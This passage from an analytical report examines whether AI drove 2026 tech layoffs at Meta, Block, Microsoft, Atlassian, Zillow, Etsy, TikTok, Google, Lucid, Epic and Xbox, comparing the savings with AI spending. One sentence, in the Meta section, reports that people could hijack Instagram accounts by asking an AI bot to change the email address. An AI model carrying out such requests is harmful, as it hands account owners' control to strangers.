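| 60% | 2.5 times as much |

By this measure, Meta could have laid off a tenth of its staff and shipped as many features as the year before, but it could not have done so after shrinking teams by 60 per cent. The teams that lost 30 to 40 per cent of their engineers also exceeded the limit, and Klaric reports that some of them struggled with their workload. Some had lost the only engineers who knew certain parts of the system.

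Counting features is a crude test, however, because a new button counts as much as a new app, and maintenance and security don't count at all. Klaric links the upheaval to a string of failures, including one in which people could take over Instagram accounts by asking an AI bot to change the email address. The timing is consistent with that link, but it does not establish that a full team would have caught the fault.

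Zuckerberg called off planning for the November cuts on the night of 19 May, hours before the first layoffs. *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan* (Shanklin, 2026) attributes the decision to the AI not being good enough. The internal data support this explanation, but employees were also in revolt and some investors were questioning what Meta had gained from its AI spending. Stan notes that Reuters could not establish why Zuckerberg changed his mind.

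### The lawsuit over how Meta chose people

On 13 July, 26 current and former employees sued Meta in a federal court in Oakland, California. They allege that the company used AI systems to select people for the May layoffs and disproportionately chose those who had taken medical, parental or family leave, according to Fortune (2026). Fox Business' *Meta employees sue on allegations company used AI to target workers* adds workers with disabilities to the groups named in the suit.

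The 71-page complaint lists several internal systems that Meta allegedly used to score and rank staff. The Next Web's *Meta sued by 26 employees who say its AI systems targeted workers* names Metamate, an AI assistant, and "second brain" agents that employees had trained themselves. The plaintiffs also say Meta used records of their keystrokes and of the tokens they consumed. Tokens are the fragments of text that an AI model reads and writes, so a token count measures how heavily someone uses AI tools.

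Such a measure could disadvantage people on leave even if nobody intended it to. Someone away for four months of the year would use about a third fewer tokens than a colleague who used them at the same rate all year, and would rank lower if Meta compared yearly totals without adjusting for absence.

Meta said the claims "lack merit and are not based on facts". Judge William Orrick refused to halt the layoffs with a temporary restraining order, an emergency measure a court can grant before hearing the full case. Carlton Fields' *Lawsuit Challenges Meta’s Use of Artificial Intelligence to Make Layoff Decisions* notes that Orrick has not ruled on the merits. The employees can still seek a longer-lasting injunction with more evidence about Meta's selection criteria, according to Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*.

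Even if the employees win, their case will provide little evidence about whether AI can do their jobs, because a company can use software to choose whom to dismiss and then give the work to other people.

### Block's claim about smaller teams

Block, which owns the payment services Square and Cash App, made the boldest claim of the four companies. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said in a letter to shareholders, quoted in Kurtenbach (2026), that "intelligence tools" had changed what it means to build and run a company. He announced that Block would cut its workforce from more than 10,000 employees to just under 6,000. Dorsey described this as a cut of nearly half, but on those numbers it was about 40 per cent.

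Block's gross profit had risen 24 per cent to $2.87 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), so falling sales do not explain its job cuts. American Banker's *Block's AI-driven staff purge comes with a warning* notes that Dorsey called 2025 a strong year.

But Block had other reasons to shrink. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) reports that the company had been restructuring since 2024 while its share price lagged, and had already made rolling job cuts, often tied to annual performance reviews. It had also invested heavily in AI tools, including one of its own called Goose. Either the restructuring or the investment in AI could have led to the announcement, so the announcement alone doesn't show which mattered more.

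Both explanations are consistent with Dorsey's wording. He credited AI tools "paired with smaller and flatter teams", and a company can remove layers of management without any AI. Fortune (2026) reported that one person who was laid off had joined only weeks earlier to build AI. This is a single case, but it is hard to explain as AI taking over routine work.

To maintain its previous output, Block needs each remaining employee to do about 1.7 times as much. Its profits are a poor early test of whether they can, because customers keep using a payment app for months or years after the engineers who built it leave. Gross profit per employee would jump at first even if the AI tools did nothing. Outages, delayed products or renewed hiring would be better signs of whether Dorsey was right.

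He predicted that other companies would make similar cuts. Many did cut jobs, but Atlassian, Meta and Microsoft cut much smaller shares of their workforces than Block did. Challenger, Gray & Christmas attributed about 4,700 job cuts across all industries to AI in February. If that count included Block's 4,000, Block accounted for most of the month's total.

### What Meta's layoffs save

Analysts at the investment bank Evercore estimated that Meta's layoffs would save roughly $3 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta First Asked Employees to Work From Home*. That implies a cost of $375,000 per employee, presumably per year. Set against the top of Meta's capital expenditure plan for 2026, the calculation is:

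8,000 × $375,000 = $3 billion

$3 billion ÷ $145 billion = 2.1 per cent

Meta's planned spending of $145 billion a year would use up the savings from its job cuts in about eight days. Closing 6,000 open roles would save another $2.25 billion if each would have cost as much as the jobs cut, but the combined savings would still equal only 3.6 per cent of the planned spending. To cover that spending from wages alone, Meta would have to cut about 387,000 jobs, almost five times as many as it had.

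Meta's cash flow figures imply capital expenditure of about $72 billion in 2025, so the plan could add $73 billion. The saving from the layoffs would pay for only 4 per cent of that increase.

Meta's May layoffs free up little money in 2026. The company recorded $1.18 billion of severance for them, or about $147,500 a person. If the savings began in August, they would total $1.25 billion by the end of the year, about as much as the severance.

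Meta got far more money from halting share buybacks and issuing debt than from its layoffs. It spent $22.9 billion on buybacks in the first half of 2025 and nothing in the first half of 2026, and it raised $24.9 billion in debt in the second quarter. Each sum is more than seven times the yearly saving from the layoffs. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reported that in October, Meta said it would also shift investment from its virtual reality business, which had lost $8.6 billion in six months, and create a new class of stock.

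Meta's spending on staff did not clearly fall either. The cost of paying employees in shares was $4.7 billion higher in the first half of 2026 than in the same period of 2025, an increase larger than the layoffs save in a year. Meta does not break this cost down by type of employee, so the increase could reflect expensive AI hires, larger awards to existing staff or both.

### Why the savings matter more for profit

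A $3 billion cut in Meta's wage bill can offset more of capital expenditure's effect on profit than comparing the two amounts suggests. Meta pays for a server at once but spreads the cost over several years in its accounts, as *depreciation*, whereas most wages reduce profit straight away.

Meta's charges for depreciation and for amortisation, the equivalent for intangible assets, came to $6.4 billion in the second quarter, up from $4.3 billion a year earlier. That is an increase of about $8 billion at an annual rate. The layoffs would offset more than a third of the increase, so Gale's word "offset" is fair, but "pay for" would overstate the savings.

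The relief won't last long if Meta keeps spending at this rate, because each year's new data centres add to depreciation in later years. Capital expenditure reached $34.9 billion in the third quarter, up from $19.4 billion a year earlier, and free cash flow fell to minus $2.1 billion. Operating income fell 37 per cent, according to Meta (2026), but a $10 billion legal settlement caused the drop. Without that charge, Gerut reports, operating income would have been $22.9 billion, about 12 per cent higher than a year earlier, while revenue grew 26 per cent.

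### Spending at the largest companies

Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft plan to spend more than Meta. The 2026 figures come from Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*, published in October. The last column uses Meta's cost of $375,000 per employee for all four companies, which is probably too high for some of them.

| Company | Planned capital expenditure, 2026 | Jobs that would cost as much in a year |
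|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $220 billion | 587,000 |
| Alphabet | up to $205 billion | 547,000 |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion | 453,000 |
| Meta | up to $145 billion | 387,000 |

The savings from Amazon's January layoffs of about 16,000 people would cover less than 3 per cent of its spending plan, and those from Microsoft's July layoffs would cover about 1 per cent of Microsoft's. Like Oracle, both companies have to find most of the money for data centres elsewhere.

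The same holds for the sector as a whole. Melissa Otto, who heads research at S&P Global's Visible Alpha, expects spending on tech infrastructure to rise from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026, according to Gerut. TrueUp had counted 196,349 tech layoffs worldwide by late October. If each of those workers had cost $375,000 a year, the annual savings would be about $74 billion, less than a fifth of the increase. The actual savings must be much lower, since few tech workers outside the largest US companies cost that much.

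So layoffs cannot explain how these companies pay for AI, but they can still be a consequence of the spending. A chief executive who expects depreciation to squeeze profits for years has a reason to cut whatever costs are easy to cut, and investors worried about the spending may want those cuts.

### Microsoft's denial

About 1,600 of Microsoft's 4,800 layoffs were at Xbox, according to Fortune's *‘Our business today is not healthy’* (2026). Most of the rest were in commercial sales. The round was about half the size of the previous year's, when Microsoft cut around 9,100 employees, according to *Microsoft is laying off 4,800 employees*. Both rounds came at the start of the company's fiscal year, a usual time to reorganise a sales force.

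Amy Coleman, Microsoft's chief people officer, told employees that AI was automating some routine tasks but that the layoffs were part of a broader effort, according to a Reuters report in Hiru News. *Microsoft Cut 4,800 Jobs While Spending $190B on AI* (Ellison, 2026) reports that Microsoft says the cuts are unrelated to its AI spending and that AI is not replacing people. The $190 billion is higher than the plan for calendar 2026 and may cover the fiscal year that began in July.

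Coleman's statement could be true even if AI reduced the number of jobs. Suppose AI handles paperwork that used to take up a tenth of each salesperson's time on a team of ten. Their manager could then run the team with nine people, and Microsoft could truthfully deny that AI had directly replaced anyone, since no machine does the tenth person's job. But Microsoft could say the same if it had cut the job because it decided to sell in a different way, and the memo does not distinguish between these explanations.

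Even at $375,000 a job, Microsoft's July layoffs save $1.8 billion a year, or about four days of its capital expenditure. Ellison reports that some analysts think workforce reductions fund the company's AI spending, but savings of this size give that view little support.

### Atlassian's "self-funding"

Atlassian, the Australian company behind the project-management software Jira, is the only case where the numbers support the funding explanation. Its chief executive, Mike Cannon-Brookes, wrote in a published letter (Atlassian, 2026) that the purpose of the cuts was to "self-fund further investment in AI and enterprise sales". About 480 of the 1,600 jobs cut were in Australia, according to Startup News' *Atlassian Cuts 1,600 Jobs to Self-Fund AI and Enterprise Push*.

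The severance bill gives a rough cost per employee. Tech Newsday's *Atlassian cuts 10% of workforce as company restructures around AI* puts the cost of the layoffs at up to $174 million, or about $109,000 a person. Atlassian promised at least 16 weeks' pay plus a week for each year of service. If the average leaver had been there four years and received 20 weeks' pay, a full year would cost about $283,000. That is an upper estimate, because the $174 million also has to cover bonuses, health insurance and other benefits. At $200,000, the figure used above for Oracle, the result is lower:

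| | Atlassian at $200,000 | Atlassian at $283,000 | Meta at $375,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 1,600 | 1,600 | 8,000 |
| Yearly saving | $320 million | $453 million | $3 billion |
| Yearly revenue | $6.4 billion | $6.4 billion | about $256 billion |
| Saving as share of revenue | 5% | 7% | 1.2% |

Atlassian's annual revenue here is four times its $1.6 billion for the last quarter of 2025. Meta's revenue is its total for three quarters of 2026 plus the midpoint of its forecast for the fourth.

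Relative to revenue, then, Atlassian saves four to six times as much as Meta. It is also not building data centres on anything like Meta's scale. Its savings of several hundred million dollars a year could pay for many AI engineers and salespeople. CRN's *Atlassian Plans 1,600 Layoffs With Savings Shift To AI, Enterprise Sales* puts the total cost of the restructuring, including office closures, at $225 million to $236 million, which the savings would cover in six to nine months.

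Cannon-Brookes also wanted the cuts to help Atlassian reach sustained profitability sooner. Any savings the company spends on AI can't also be kept as profit, and the letter does not include a breakdown of how much would go to each.

Atlassian did face pressure on profits. Its shares had lost more than half their value since January in the sell-off of software shares over AI, according to The Next Web's *Atlassian is cutting 1,600 jobs and replacing its CTO*. AI was therefore a problem for Atlassian's market as well as something it wanted to invest in.

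Cannon-Brookes wrote that Atlassian's approach was not to replace people with AI, but that it would be "disingenuous" to pretend AI didn't change the number of roles needed in some areas. HR Leader describes this as a change of stance from the previous round of cuts in July 2025. Cannon-Brookes had earlier predicted that Atlassian would employ more engineers in five years.

### The autumn rounds

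Meta called off what may have been the biggest round of tech layoffs planned for November 2026. One of its human resources executives had projected that total cuts would at least match the roughly 25 per cent of three years earlier. A quarter of Meta's staff at the end of 2025 is about 19,700 people, so after the 8,000 layoffs in May, about 11,700 cuts would have been left for November. Challenger counted 6,949 cuts at all US-based tech companies that month.

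Going by Challenger's totals, no US-based tech company in October or November blamed AI for a round of layoffs as large as Meta's in May. The totals don't cover companies based elsewhere.

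## The August cuts at Zillow, Etsy, TikTok and Google

Zillow, Etsy, TikTok and Google disclosed about 1,020 layoffs on 4 and 5 August 2026, the week news outlets reported that the year's tech layoffs had passed the 2025 total. None of the four companies named AI as the cause.

| Company | Jobs | Reason the company gave | Link to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zillow | just over 500, about 7% of staff | Cost discipline and efficiency | Background: staff were learning to use AI, but Zillow did not connect this to the cuts |
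| Etsy | about 220, or 12% | A simpler structure and faster decisions | Background: Etsy said AI was changing work there but denied that it drove the cuts |
| TikTok, Nashville | 250 | Streamlining operations | No evidence: TikTok did not answer the question |
| Google, Washington state | 52 | None in its legal notice | No evidence |

These layoffs equal 0.8 per cent of the 125,759 on Lee's list on 6 August, or less than two days of layoffs at the year's average pace. Fast Company's *Tech layoffs August update* (2026) named all four companies in its headline, although the 2026 total was already ahead of 2025's without them. By 2 September the lead had shrunk to 699, so if Lee counted the cuts at all four companies, 2026 would have been behind 2025 without them.

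### Zillow and its costs

Jeremy Wacksman, Zillow's chief executive, announced the layoffs on the company blog on 4 August. He wrote that they were about "ensuring we have a disciplined cost structure and getting more efficient", according to GeekWire. McNamara (2026) noted in *Zillow announces second major round of layoffs this year* that the cut was one of the largest in Zillow's history as a share of staff, but much smaller than the 25 per cent cut that followed the closure of its Zillow Offers business in 2021.

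Zillow's finances support the cost explanation. Second-quarter revenue rose 18 per cent to $772 million, but the company made a net loss of $4 million, compared with a $2 million profit a year earlier, according to The Close's *Zillow Cuts More Than 500 Jobs as Q2 Revenue Rises 18%* (2026). GeekWire reported that spending on rental listings, loan officers, advertising and legal bills had been growing almost as fast as revenue. In May, executives had promised investors that this spending growth would ease in the second half of the year. Zillow was also due in court in August for an antitrust case over a $100 million rental-listings deal with its rival Redfin.

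At $200,000 a year per employee, the figure used above for Oracle, employing 500 fewer people would save Zillow $25 million a quarter, about six times its second-quarter loss. Shareholders also had reason to want lower costs. Zillow's shares had fallen more than 47 per cent since January, according to Real Estate News' *Zillow cuts 500+ roles ahead of Q2 earnings release* (2026).

Many of the people Zillow laid off were probably highly paid. FOX 13 Seattle's *Zillow layoffs to affect 'just over' 500 employees; 91 in WA* (2026) reported that most of the 91 jobs cut in Washington state belonged to senior staff, including 14 at principal level and eight directors or senior directors. Product and engineering made up more than a third of those jobs. But Washington accounts for less than a fifth of the layoffs, and Zillow did not disclose which teams lost jobs elsewhere.

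News outlets disagreed about whether AI played a role in Zillow's cuts. KIRO 7's *Zillow slashes 500+ jobs as company leans harder into AI* (2026) linked the cuts to AI in its headline, though the article acknowledged that Zillow had not said whether AI was a factor. AlgeriaTech wrote that Zillow's leadership had explicitly denied it. In his quoted statements, Wacksman neither links the cuts to AI nor denies a link, and Zillow did not immediately respond when Real Estate News asked.

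In April, Wacksman told property executives that Zillow was retraining its employees to use AI and that the gains were "small, but they're compounding". In May he told investors that Zillow was "rapidly becoming an AI-native company". If the gains were still small in April, AI is unlikely to have taken on 7 per cent of the company's work by August, although he may have been planning for future gains.

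Zillow had also let about 200 employees go in January, for what it described as performance reasons. It had 7,058 employees at the end of March, only ten fewer than at the end of 2025, so it had mostly replaced those people rather than removed their jobs. The January cuts therefore don't fit the usual meaning of a layoff well. Later headcounts will show whether Zillow also refills the jobs it cut in August.

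### Etsy's denial

On 5 August, Etsy disclosed about 220 layoffs in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, leaving about 1,600 employees (*Current Report (Form 8-K)*, 2026). Etsy said the cuts were meant to simplify its structure and "improve coordination and speed of decision-making". Most of the jobs were in product and engineering.

Etsy's chief executive, Kruti Patel Goyal, told shareholders that the layoffs were "not a cost cutting move", and told staff that savings were a consequence of the restructuring and not its aim, according to Retail TouchPoints' *Etsy Cuts 12% of Workforce to Move Faster* (2026). *Etsy Announces Layoffs after $1.4 Billion Infusion in Cash* (Steiner, 2026) quotes the part of her staff letter that explains the timing. She wrote that teams were about to plan for 2027, and she didn't want them to build those plans around an organisation that needed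 to change.

Etsy was certainly not short of money. It reported a net loss of $46.6 million for the quarter, but the loss came from Depop, the second-hand fashion site it had just sold to eBay:

$114.3 million profit from continuing business − $160.9 million loss from discontinued business = −$46.6 million

Etsy's operating income rose from $94.1 million to $125.2 million, according to Retail Insight Network (2026). The sale had also brought in $1.4 billion in cash six days before the announcement, Steiner reported. On 3 August, the day the board's audit committee approved the layoffs, it authorised Etsy to buy back up to $2 billion of its own shares.

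Etsy could therefore have afforded to keep the 220 employees, but it may still have cut them partly to save money. If each cost $200,000 a year, together they would cost $44 million, about 9 per cent of annual operating income at the second-quarter rate. A partner at Elliott Management, an activist investor, sits on Etsy's board. Such investors often press companies to cut costs, although Steiner does not report that Elliott asked for these layoffs.

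Etsy expected charges of about $35 million, or $159,000 for each person laid off, slightly more than Meta's $147,500. Departing employees were to get at least 16 weeks' pay, with more for longer service, and up to a year of continued healthcare support.

Goyal wrote that Etsy's opportunity was to combine talented people with powerful technology "and not replace one with the other". But she also told employees that "AI is changing how all of us work" (Howland, 2026, *Etsy slashes workforce by 12%, laying off 220*). Both statements can be true, since AI can shrink a team without doing any one person's job, as in the Microsoft example above.

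Etsy has a particular reason to be careful about AI because it built its business on handmade goods. Wahba (2026), in *Etsy’s new CEO cracks down on AI listings*, reported in October that Goyal was tightening the rules on AI listings while using the technology to improve search and flag violations. Announcing that AI had replaced 220 employees would not have appealed to the sellers or the buyers she was trying to win back. Her denial is therefore weaker evidence than one from a company with nothing to lose by naming AI, but it may still be true.

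AI counts can also include layoffs that the company says were not caused by AI. Monday.com's co-founder Eran Zinman told employees in July that its cut "was not made to reduce costs or replace people with AI", according to *Tech Companies That Have Made Layoffs from 2022 to 2026* (Mousicos, 2023), a list that the technology site Tech.co still updates. TradingPlatforms' analyst nevertheless included Monday.com among the companies whose layoffs were blamed on AI.

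### TikTok's moderators in Nashville

Content moderators review videos, comments and accounts that software or users have flagged. They decide whether to remove each one, limit who can see it or leave it up. Software can block many clear violations by itself, so human moderators are most useful when the decision depends on context, such as whether a video is a threat or a joke.

TikTok's US operator, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, announced on 5 August that it would close its Nashville office and lay off 250 employees. It said it wanted to "streamline our operations and better align our teams for long-term growth", according to *TikTok to close Nashville office, lay off 250 employees* (2026). Workers learned of the decision by email that morning, and several were logged out of their company devices, according to a New York Times passage quoted in *TikTok shutters Nashville office, lays off 250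 employees* (Hutchinson, 2026). The closing date was 5 October.

It is unclear how many of the 250 were moderators. The operator did not list their roles in the WARN notice it filed with Tennessee. Nashville council member Terry Vo said that some of the jobs involved content moderation, and Hutchinson said the office housed part of the US moderation team. AlgeriaTech wrote that the closure "targeted exactly that function".

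The moderators' work could have gone to software, to other offices or to nobody:

- **Automated:** TikTok did not answer when asked whether AI was a factor, and the statements that news outlets quoted do not mention automated moderation.
- **Moved:** A spokesperson said the decision was specific to Nashville and would bring teams closer together. That suggests other offices will take over the work, but the company declined to comment on replacing the lost capacity.
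- **Ended:** This is the least likely, because TikTok still has to moderate its US platform. Its US operator had reported only a month earlier that it had removed more than 8.4 million videos.

Moving the work to other offices fits TikTok's explanation best, but automation could also play a part, since the remaining teams could take on the Nashville work with more help from software. The number of moderators before and after October, and the share of videos that software removed without human review, would help settle the question.

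TikTok also cut jobs in Dublin in August, and more of them than in Nashville. The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026) reported that the company was making redundancies there while creating 320 new posts, for a net loss of about 300 workers. That implies about 620 redundancies. A tracker should count all 620, although the Dublin workforce would shrink by only about half that number. By 15 September, TikTok was planning further layoffs in the city, according to The Irish Times' *Fresh fears for Dublin jobs as TikTok plans lay-offs* (2026).

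TikTok also cut 75 jobs in Bellevue, near Seattle, most of them in its online shopping business (Bishop, 2026, *TikTok cuts 75 jobs in Seattle area, hitting e-commerce teams*). Mousicos put that business at roughly 1,700 employees, so it lost at most about 4 per cent of its staff. Automated moderation can't explain this round, because the jobs were mainly in e-commerce.

### Google's notice in Washington state

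Google disclosed 52 layoffs in a WARN notice it filed on 5 August. Those laid off included software engineers, engineering and product managers, user-experience designers, recruiters and mechatronics engineers, who combine mechanical and electronic design. Stan (2026) reported in *Google layoffs hit 52 jobs in Washington state* that 49 of them worked in seven buildings in Kirkland, Redmond and Seattle, and three worked remotely.

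These were layoffs, not voluntary exits, since WARN notices leave out people who accept a buyout. In the notice, Google gave no reason for the cuts but said they were permanent and that it was not relocating the work or contracting it out of the state. Fast Company described the cuts as a team-level reorganisation. Nothing in the notice connects them to AI, and the roles are too varied to suggest a single task that software might have taken over.

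Saving money is an unlikely motive for cutting the 52 jobs. At $375,000 a year each, the figure used above for Meta, they would cost about as much in a year as Alphabet plans to spend on capital expenditure in 50 minutes.

Some of the layoffs began before the August headlines. Google started telling employees on 8 July, and their last days ran from early September to 4 October. KIRO 7's *Google layoffs 52 people in Kirkland, Redmond, and Seattle* (2026) reported the same notice in early September, so anyone tallying layoffs from headlines could have counted the cut twice.

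Federal law probably didn't require Google to file. Washington is one of its largest engineering hubs outside California, so 52 people across seven buildings would fall far short of the thresholds for sites that stay open. Google may have filed under a state rule or as a precaution. Stan noted that Google had also cut jobs in its cloud division earlier in the summer, including in cybersecurity teams, but that Business Insider could not say how many.

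Four of Google's most senior AI researchers, including Jeff Dean, left in the same week to found startups. They chose to leave, so their departures are attrition if Google does not replace them.

Zillow, Google and TikTok disclosed a combined 218 layoffs in Washington state in August. *Seattle's smaller tech layoffs are adding up* (Clarridge, 2026) reported in September that dozens of smaller cuts were adding to the major ones while the region's information jobs stagnated. The major cuts still account for most of the job losses. A single Amazon notice in February covered 2,200 jobs in the state, about ten times the August figure (Mullick, 2026, *Major layoffs of 2026*).

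### Salesforce, LinkedIn and Rapid7

The Chinese site IT之家 also mentioned new cuts at Salesforce, LinkedIn and Rapid7 in the week after the milestone. Salesforce had cited AI when it cut fewer than 1,000 jobs in February, in areas including marketing, data analytics and its Agentforce AI unit. Mullick reported that the company said AI had reduced the number of support cases, so it no longer needed to refill some support engineering posts. That explains the unfilled posts better than the marketing layoffs, and it may not apply to the August round.

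Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, denied in July that AI was replacing its employees, but it was referring to different layoffs. The August cuts at LinkedIn and the security firm Rapid7 are not in themselves evidence for or against AI as the cause.

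## Lucid, Epic Games and Xbox: cuts with other causes

The electric carmaker Lucid, the Fortnite developer Epic Games and Microsoft's games division Xbox all cut jobs in 2026 because their products earned too little relative to their costs. Epic's chief executive said the layoffs had nothing to do with AI, and neither Lucid nor Xbox gave AI as a reason. All three described their problems in enough detail to test at least part of each explanation.

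### Lucid built more cars than it sold

Lucid cut jobs twice in the first half of the year. In a February filing, it announced that it would cut about 12 per cent of its US workforce, excluding hourly production workers. Bloomberg Law's *Lucid Cuts Hundreds of Workers in Latest Blow to EV Industry* (2026) gave the same cut as 12 per cent of the global workforce and estimated that it affected hundreds of people.

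The second round, on 22 June, covered about 18 per cent of the US workforce and included factory workers and contractors, according to Lucid's *Form 8-K* (2026). Lucid did not give the number of jobs in the filing, but Sellers (2026) reported 1,500 in *Lucid Motors cuts 18% of staff in second mass layoff of 2026*. That figure includes contractors, so a strict count of Lucid's own layoffs would be lower.

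Lucid made its June cuts because it was building too many cars. It built 4,774 in the second quarter and delivered 3,953, which added 821 to its stock. It then ended the second shift at its Arizona factory because it had decided to build fewer cars and had no work for that shift. *Lucid Production Plunges As The EV Maker Tries To Clear Inventory* (Dnistran, 2026) reported that Lucid built only 2,954 cars in the third quarter and delivered 3,806. Its stock therefore fell by 852, slightly more than it had risen in the second quarter.

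Demand was weak compared with Lucid's plans but had not collapsed. Compared with a year earlier, deliveries rose 19 per cent in the second quarter and fell 6.7 per cent in the third. Bloomberg Law's *Lucid Cutting 18% of US Staff as EV Maker Retrenches Further* (2026) called it "wavering demand", which fits those figures.

Lucid was also losing a great deal of money on each car. Lucid's *Form 8-K* (2026) for the second quarter gives revenue of $405 million and a cost of revenue of $832 million, so the gross loss was:

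($832 million − $405 million) ÷ 3,953 cars = about $108,000 per car delivered

That figure includes $299 million of write-downs, which a company records when its inventory is worth less than it paid or has promised to pay. Without them, the gross loss would have been about $32,000 a car. The net loss, which also covers research, sales staff and interest, was about $262,000 a car. Much of the research is for models that Lucid does not yet sell, so the net figure overstates the loss from making one more car.

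Lucid expected the June job cuts to save $158 million a year, or about $40 million a quarter, which is only 4 per cent of its second-quarter net loss of $1.03 billion. It expected to free far more cash, $600 million to $800 million in 2026, by reducing its inventory. Closing the shift also helps reduce inventory, because Lucid no longer has to buy parts for cars that would sit unsold.

Lucid depends on its backers to cover its large losses. Its operations and investments used $1.48 billion more than they brought in during the second quarter. It raised $1.55 billion that quarter, including $1.25 billion from related parties (major shareholders and others with close ties to the company). In November, its main shareholder, Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, increased a loan to Lucid by $1.75 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lucid Group Q3 2026* (2026). That raised the money available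 to $3.75 billion, which Lucid said would last into the fourth quarter of 2027.

Lucid (2026) reported that it used roughly $1 billion in cash in the third quarter, 30 per cent less than in the second. At that rate, $3.75 billion would run out in the third quarter of 2027, before or soon after the planned launch of its cheaper midsize car. Lucid therefore has to keep cutting its spending even with the new loan, and further layoffs are one way to do that.

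### Epic Games and the fall in Fortnite playing time

Epic Games laid off more than 1,000 people on 24 March. NDTV's *Fortnite Maker Epic Games To Lay Off 1,000 Employees* put this at roughly 20 per cent of the workforce, while Video Games Chronicle's *‘I’m sorry we’re here again’* said it could be as much as 23 per cent.

Epic's chief executive, Tim Sweeney, told staff that people had been playing Fortnite less since 2025 and that the company was "spending significantly more than we're making". In his note, published as Epic Games' *Today's layoffs* (2026), he also blamed slower industry growth, weaker spending by players, and current consoles selling less well than the previous generation.

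Fortnite is free to play, and Epic earns money from it mainly when players buy outfits and other extras. When people play less, they have fewer occasions to buy, so revenue can fall within months. Developer costs don't fall with it, because developers have to produce a new season whether ten million or twenty million people play. Epic can reduce those costs only by making less or employing fewer people.

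Sweeney wrote that the layoffs "aren't related to AI" and that if AI made developers more productive, Epic would still want as many good ones as it could get. He may have had a reason to play AI down, since many players and game developers dislike its use in games. But Epic's other decisions that day support him. It closed three Fortnite game modes and identified more than $500 million of savings in contracting, marketing and unfilled jobs. If AI had taken over the work of 1,000 people, Epic would not have needed to drop modes or cut its marketing.

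If each of the 1,000 employees cost Epic $200,000 a year, the figure used above for Oracle, laying them off would save $200 million a year. The layoffs were therefore probably the smaller part of Epic's savings.

The 2025 drop in playing time cannot be the whole explanation either, because Epic was already spending more than it earned. When the company laid off about 16 per cent of its staff in 2023, Sweeney wrote in Epic Games' *Layoffs at Epic* that it had been spending far more than it earned "for a while now". Fortnite was growing again at the time, but mostly through games made by outside creators. Epic shares revenue with those creators, so an hour spent in one of their games earned it less than an hour in its own. Epic is privately owned and does not publish full accounts, so outsiders can't calculate how much each problem contributed.

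### Xbox had expanded faster than its audience

Xbox cut 1,600 jobs on 6 July, as part of the Microsoft round described above, and said it would cut another 1,600 by the end of June 2027. Herrera (2026) reported that the full 3,200 were about 20 per cent of Xbox's staff. Microsoft's total of 4,800 includes only the first 1,600, so a tracker that counts the whole Xbox plan at once would list 6,400 for Microsoft.

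Asha Sharma, who became chief executive of Xbox in February, wrote that "our business today is not healthy" in a memo reproduced in Insider Gaming's *Asha Sharma’s Full Memo On Xbox Layoffs*. She wrote that Xbox's profit margins were between a third and a tenth of those at comparable businesses. Xbox had bet on its Game Pass subscription, on releasing games for rival devices and on owning more studios, but by her account none of these had grown as fast as it expected. When the core business weakened, she wrote, Xbox "added more teams, more investment, and more time".

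Sharma had already given the main figures in June, in Xbox's *Next 100 Days* (2026). Xbox expected to end its fiscal year with a margin of about 3 per cent. Excluding Activision Blizzard King, the games publisher Microsoft bought in 2023, Xbox had invested more than $20 billion over five years while its annual revenue fell by nearly half a billion dollars.

Xbox's platform teams, which run the console software and online services, had grown by 40 per cent since the current consoles went on sale in 2020, although player numbers and playing time had fallen. Returning those teams to their earlier size would mean cutting 29 per cent of their jobs (0.4 ÷ 1.4).

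Xbox also faced rising costs for parts. By February it was paying more than twice as much for console storage as it had the previous autumn, and the price had doubled again by June. Memory prices followed a similar path. Sharma wrote that Xbox could not make as many consoles as players wanted to buy. Technology Magazine's *Why Xbox is Cutting 3,200 Roles & Offloading Four Studios* reports that hardware revenue fell 33 per cent in a quarter, but part of that fall may reflect a shortage of consoles rather than weak demand. Revenue from content and services, which don't depend on new parts, fell by only 5 per cent.

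Sharma did not mention AI in either memo. But AI data centres need the same kinds of memory and storage, and their demand is the main cause of the shortage. AI therefore made Xbox's situation worse, though not by taking over its employees' work.

Axios' *Microsoft overhauls Xbox amid broader cuts* (2026) pointed to a second possible connection, that Microsoft's AI spending puts pressure on Xbox to become more profitable. That is plausible, but the savings at Xbox, like those from the rest of Microsoft's July round, would cover very little of that spending. Sharma also said Xbox would invest as much in the coming year as it ever had.

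Four studios are also leaving Xbox. Two are becoming independent and two are going to new owners. Their staff will no longer appear in Microsoft's headcount, but people who keep their jobs at the same studio have not been laid off.

### Two equipment suppliers

ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto chips, announced about 1,700 job cuts in January 2026, roughly 4 per cent of its workforce. Most were management jobs in its technology and IT departments. ASML said its engineers were losing too much time to slow internal processes and wanted to get back to engineering.

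ASML reported record quarterly orders on the same day, so falling demand cannot explain these cuts. Chipmakers were buying its machines largely to meet demand from AI data centres, so ASML was profiting from the AI boom while it cut jobs.

Ericsson, the Swedish telecoms equipment maker on Lee's list, said in January that it planned to cut about 1,600 jobs in Sweden to lower its costs. Its market had weakened because mobile operators buy most of their equipment when they build a new network, and many had finished the main part of their 5G networks.

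### How low interest rates fed the hiring

Apart from AI, the most common explanation from executives and analysts for layoffs across the sector is overhiring during the pandemic. Lee also gave this as part of the reason for the 2023 peak. The US Federal Reserve kept its main interest rate close to zero from March 2020 to March 2022, then raised it to more than 5 per cent by the middle of 2023.

Low interest rates make distant profits more valuable. An investor who could earn 1 per cent a year elsewhere would pay about $91 today for $100 of profit due in ten years, but only $61 if they could earn 5 per cent. Such a rise therefore cuts the value of a startup that loses money now in the hope of large profits later by about a third. While rates were low, investors funded rapid hiring at these companies. When rates rose, they wanted profits sooner, and wages were usually the largest cost a startup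 could cut.

Large, profitable companies depended less on outside money, but they also hired heavily. The table uses the staff numbers and revenue from their annual reports. Microsoft's fiscal years end in June and the others' in December.

| | Staff, 2019 | Staff, 2022 | Staff, 2025 | Revenue per employee, 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 45,000 | 86,000 | 79,000 | $1.57m | $1.35m | $2.55m |
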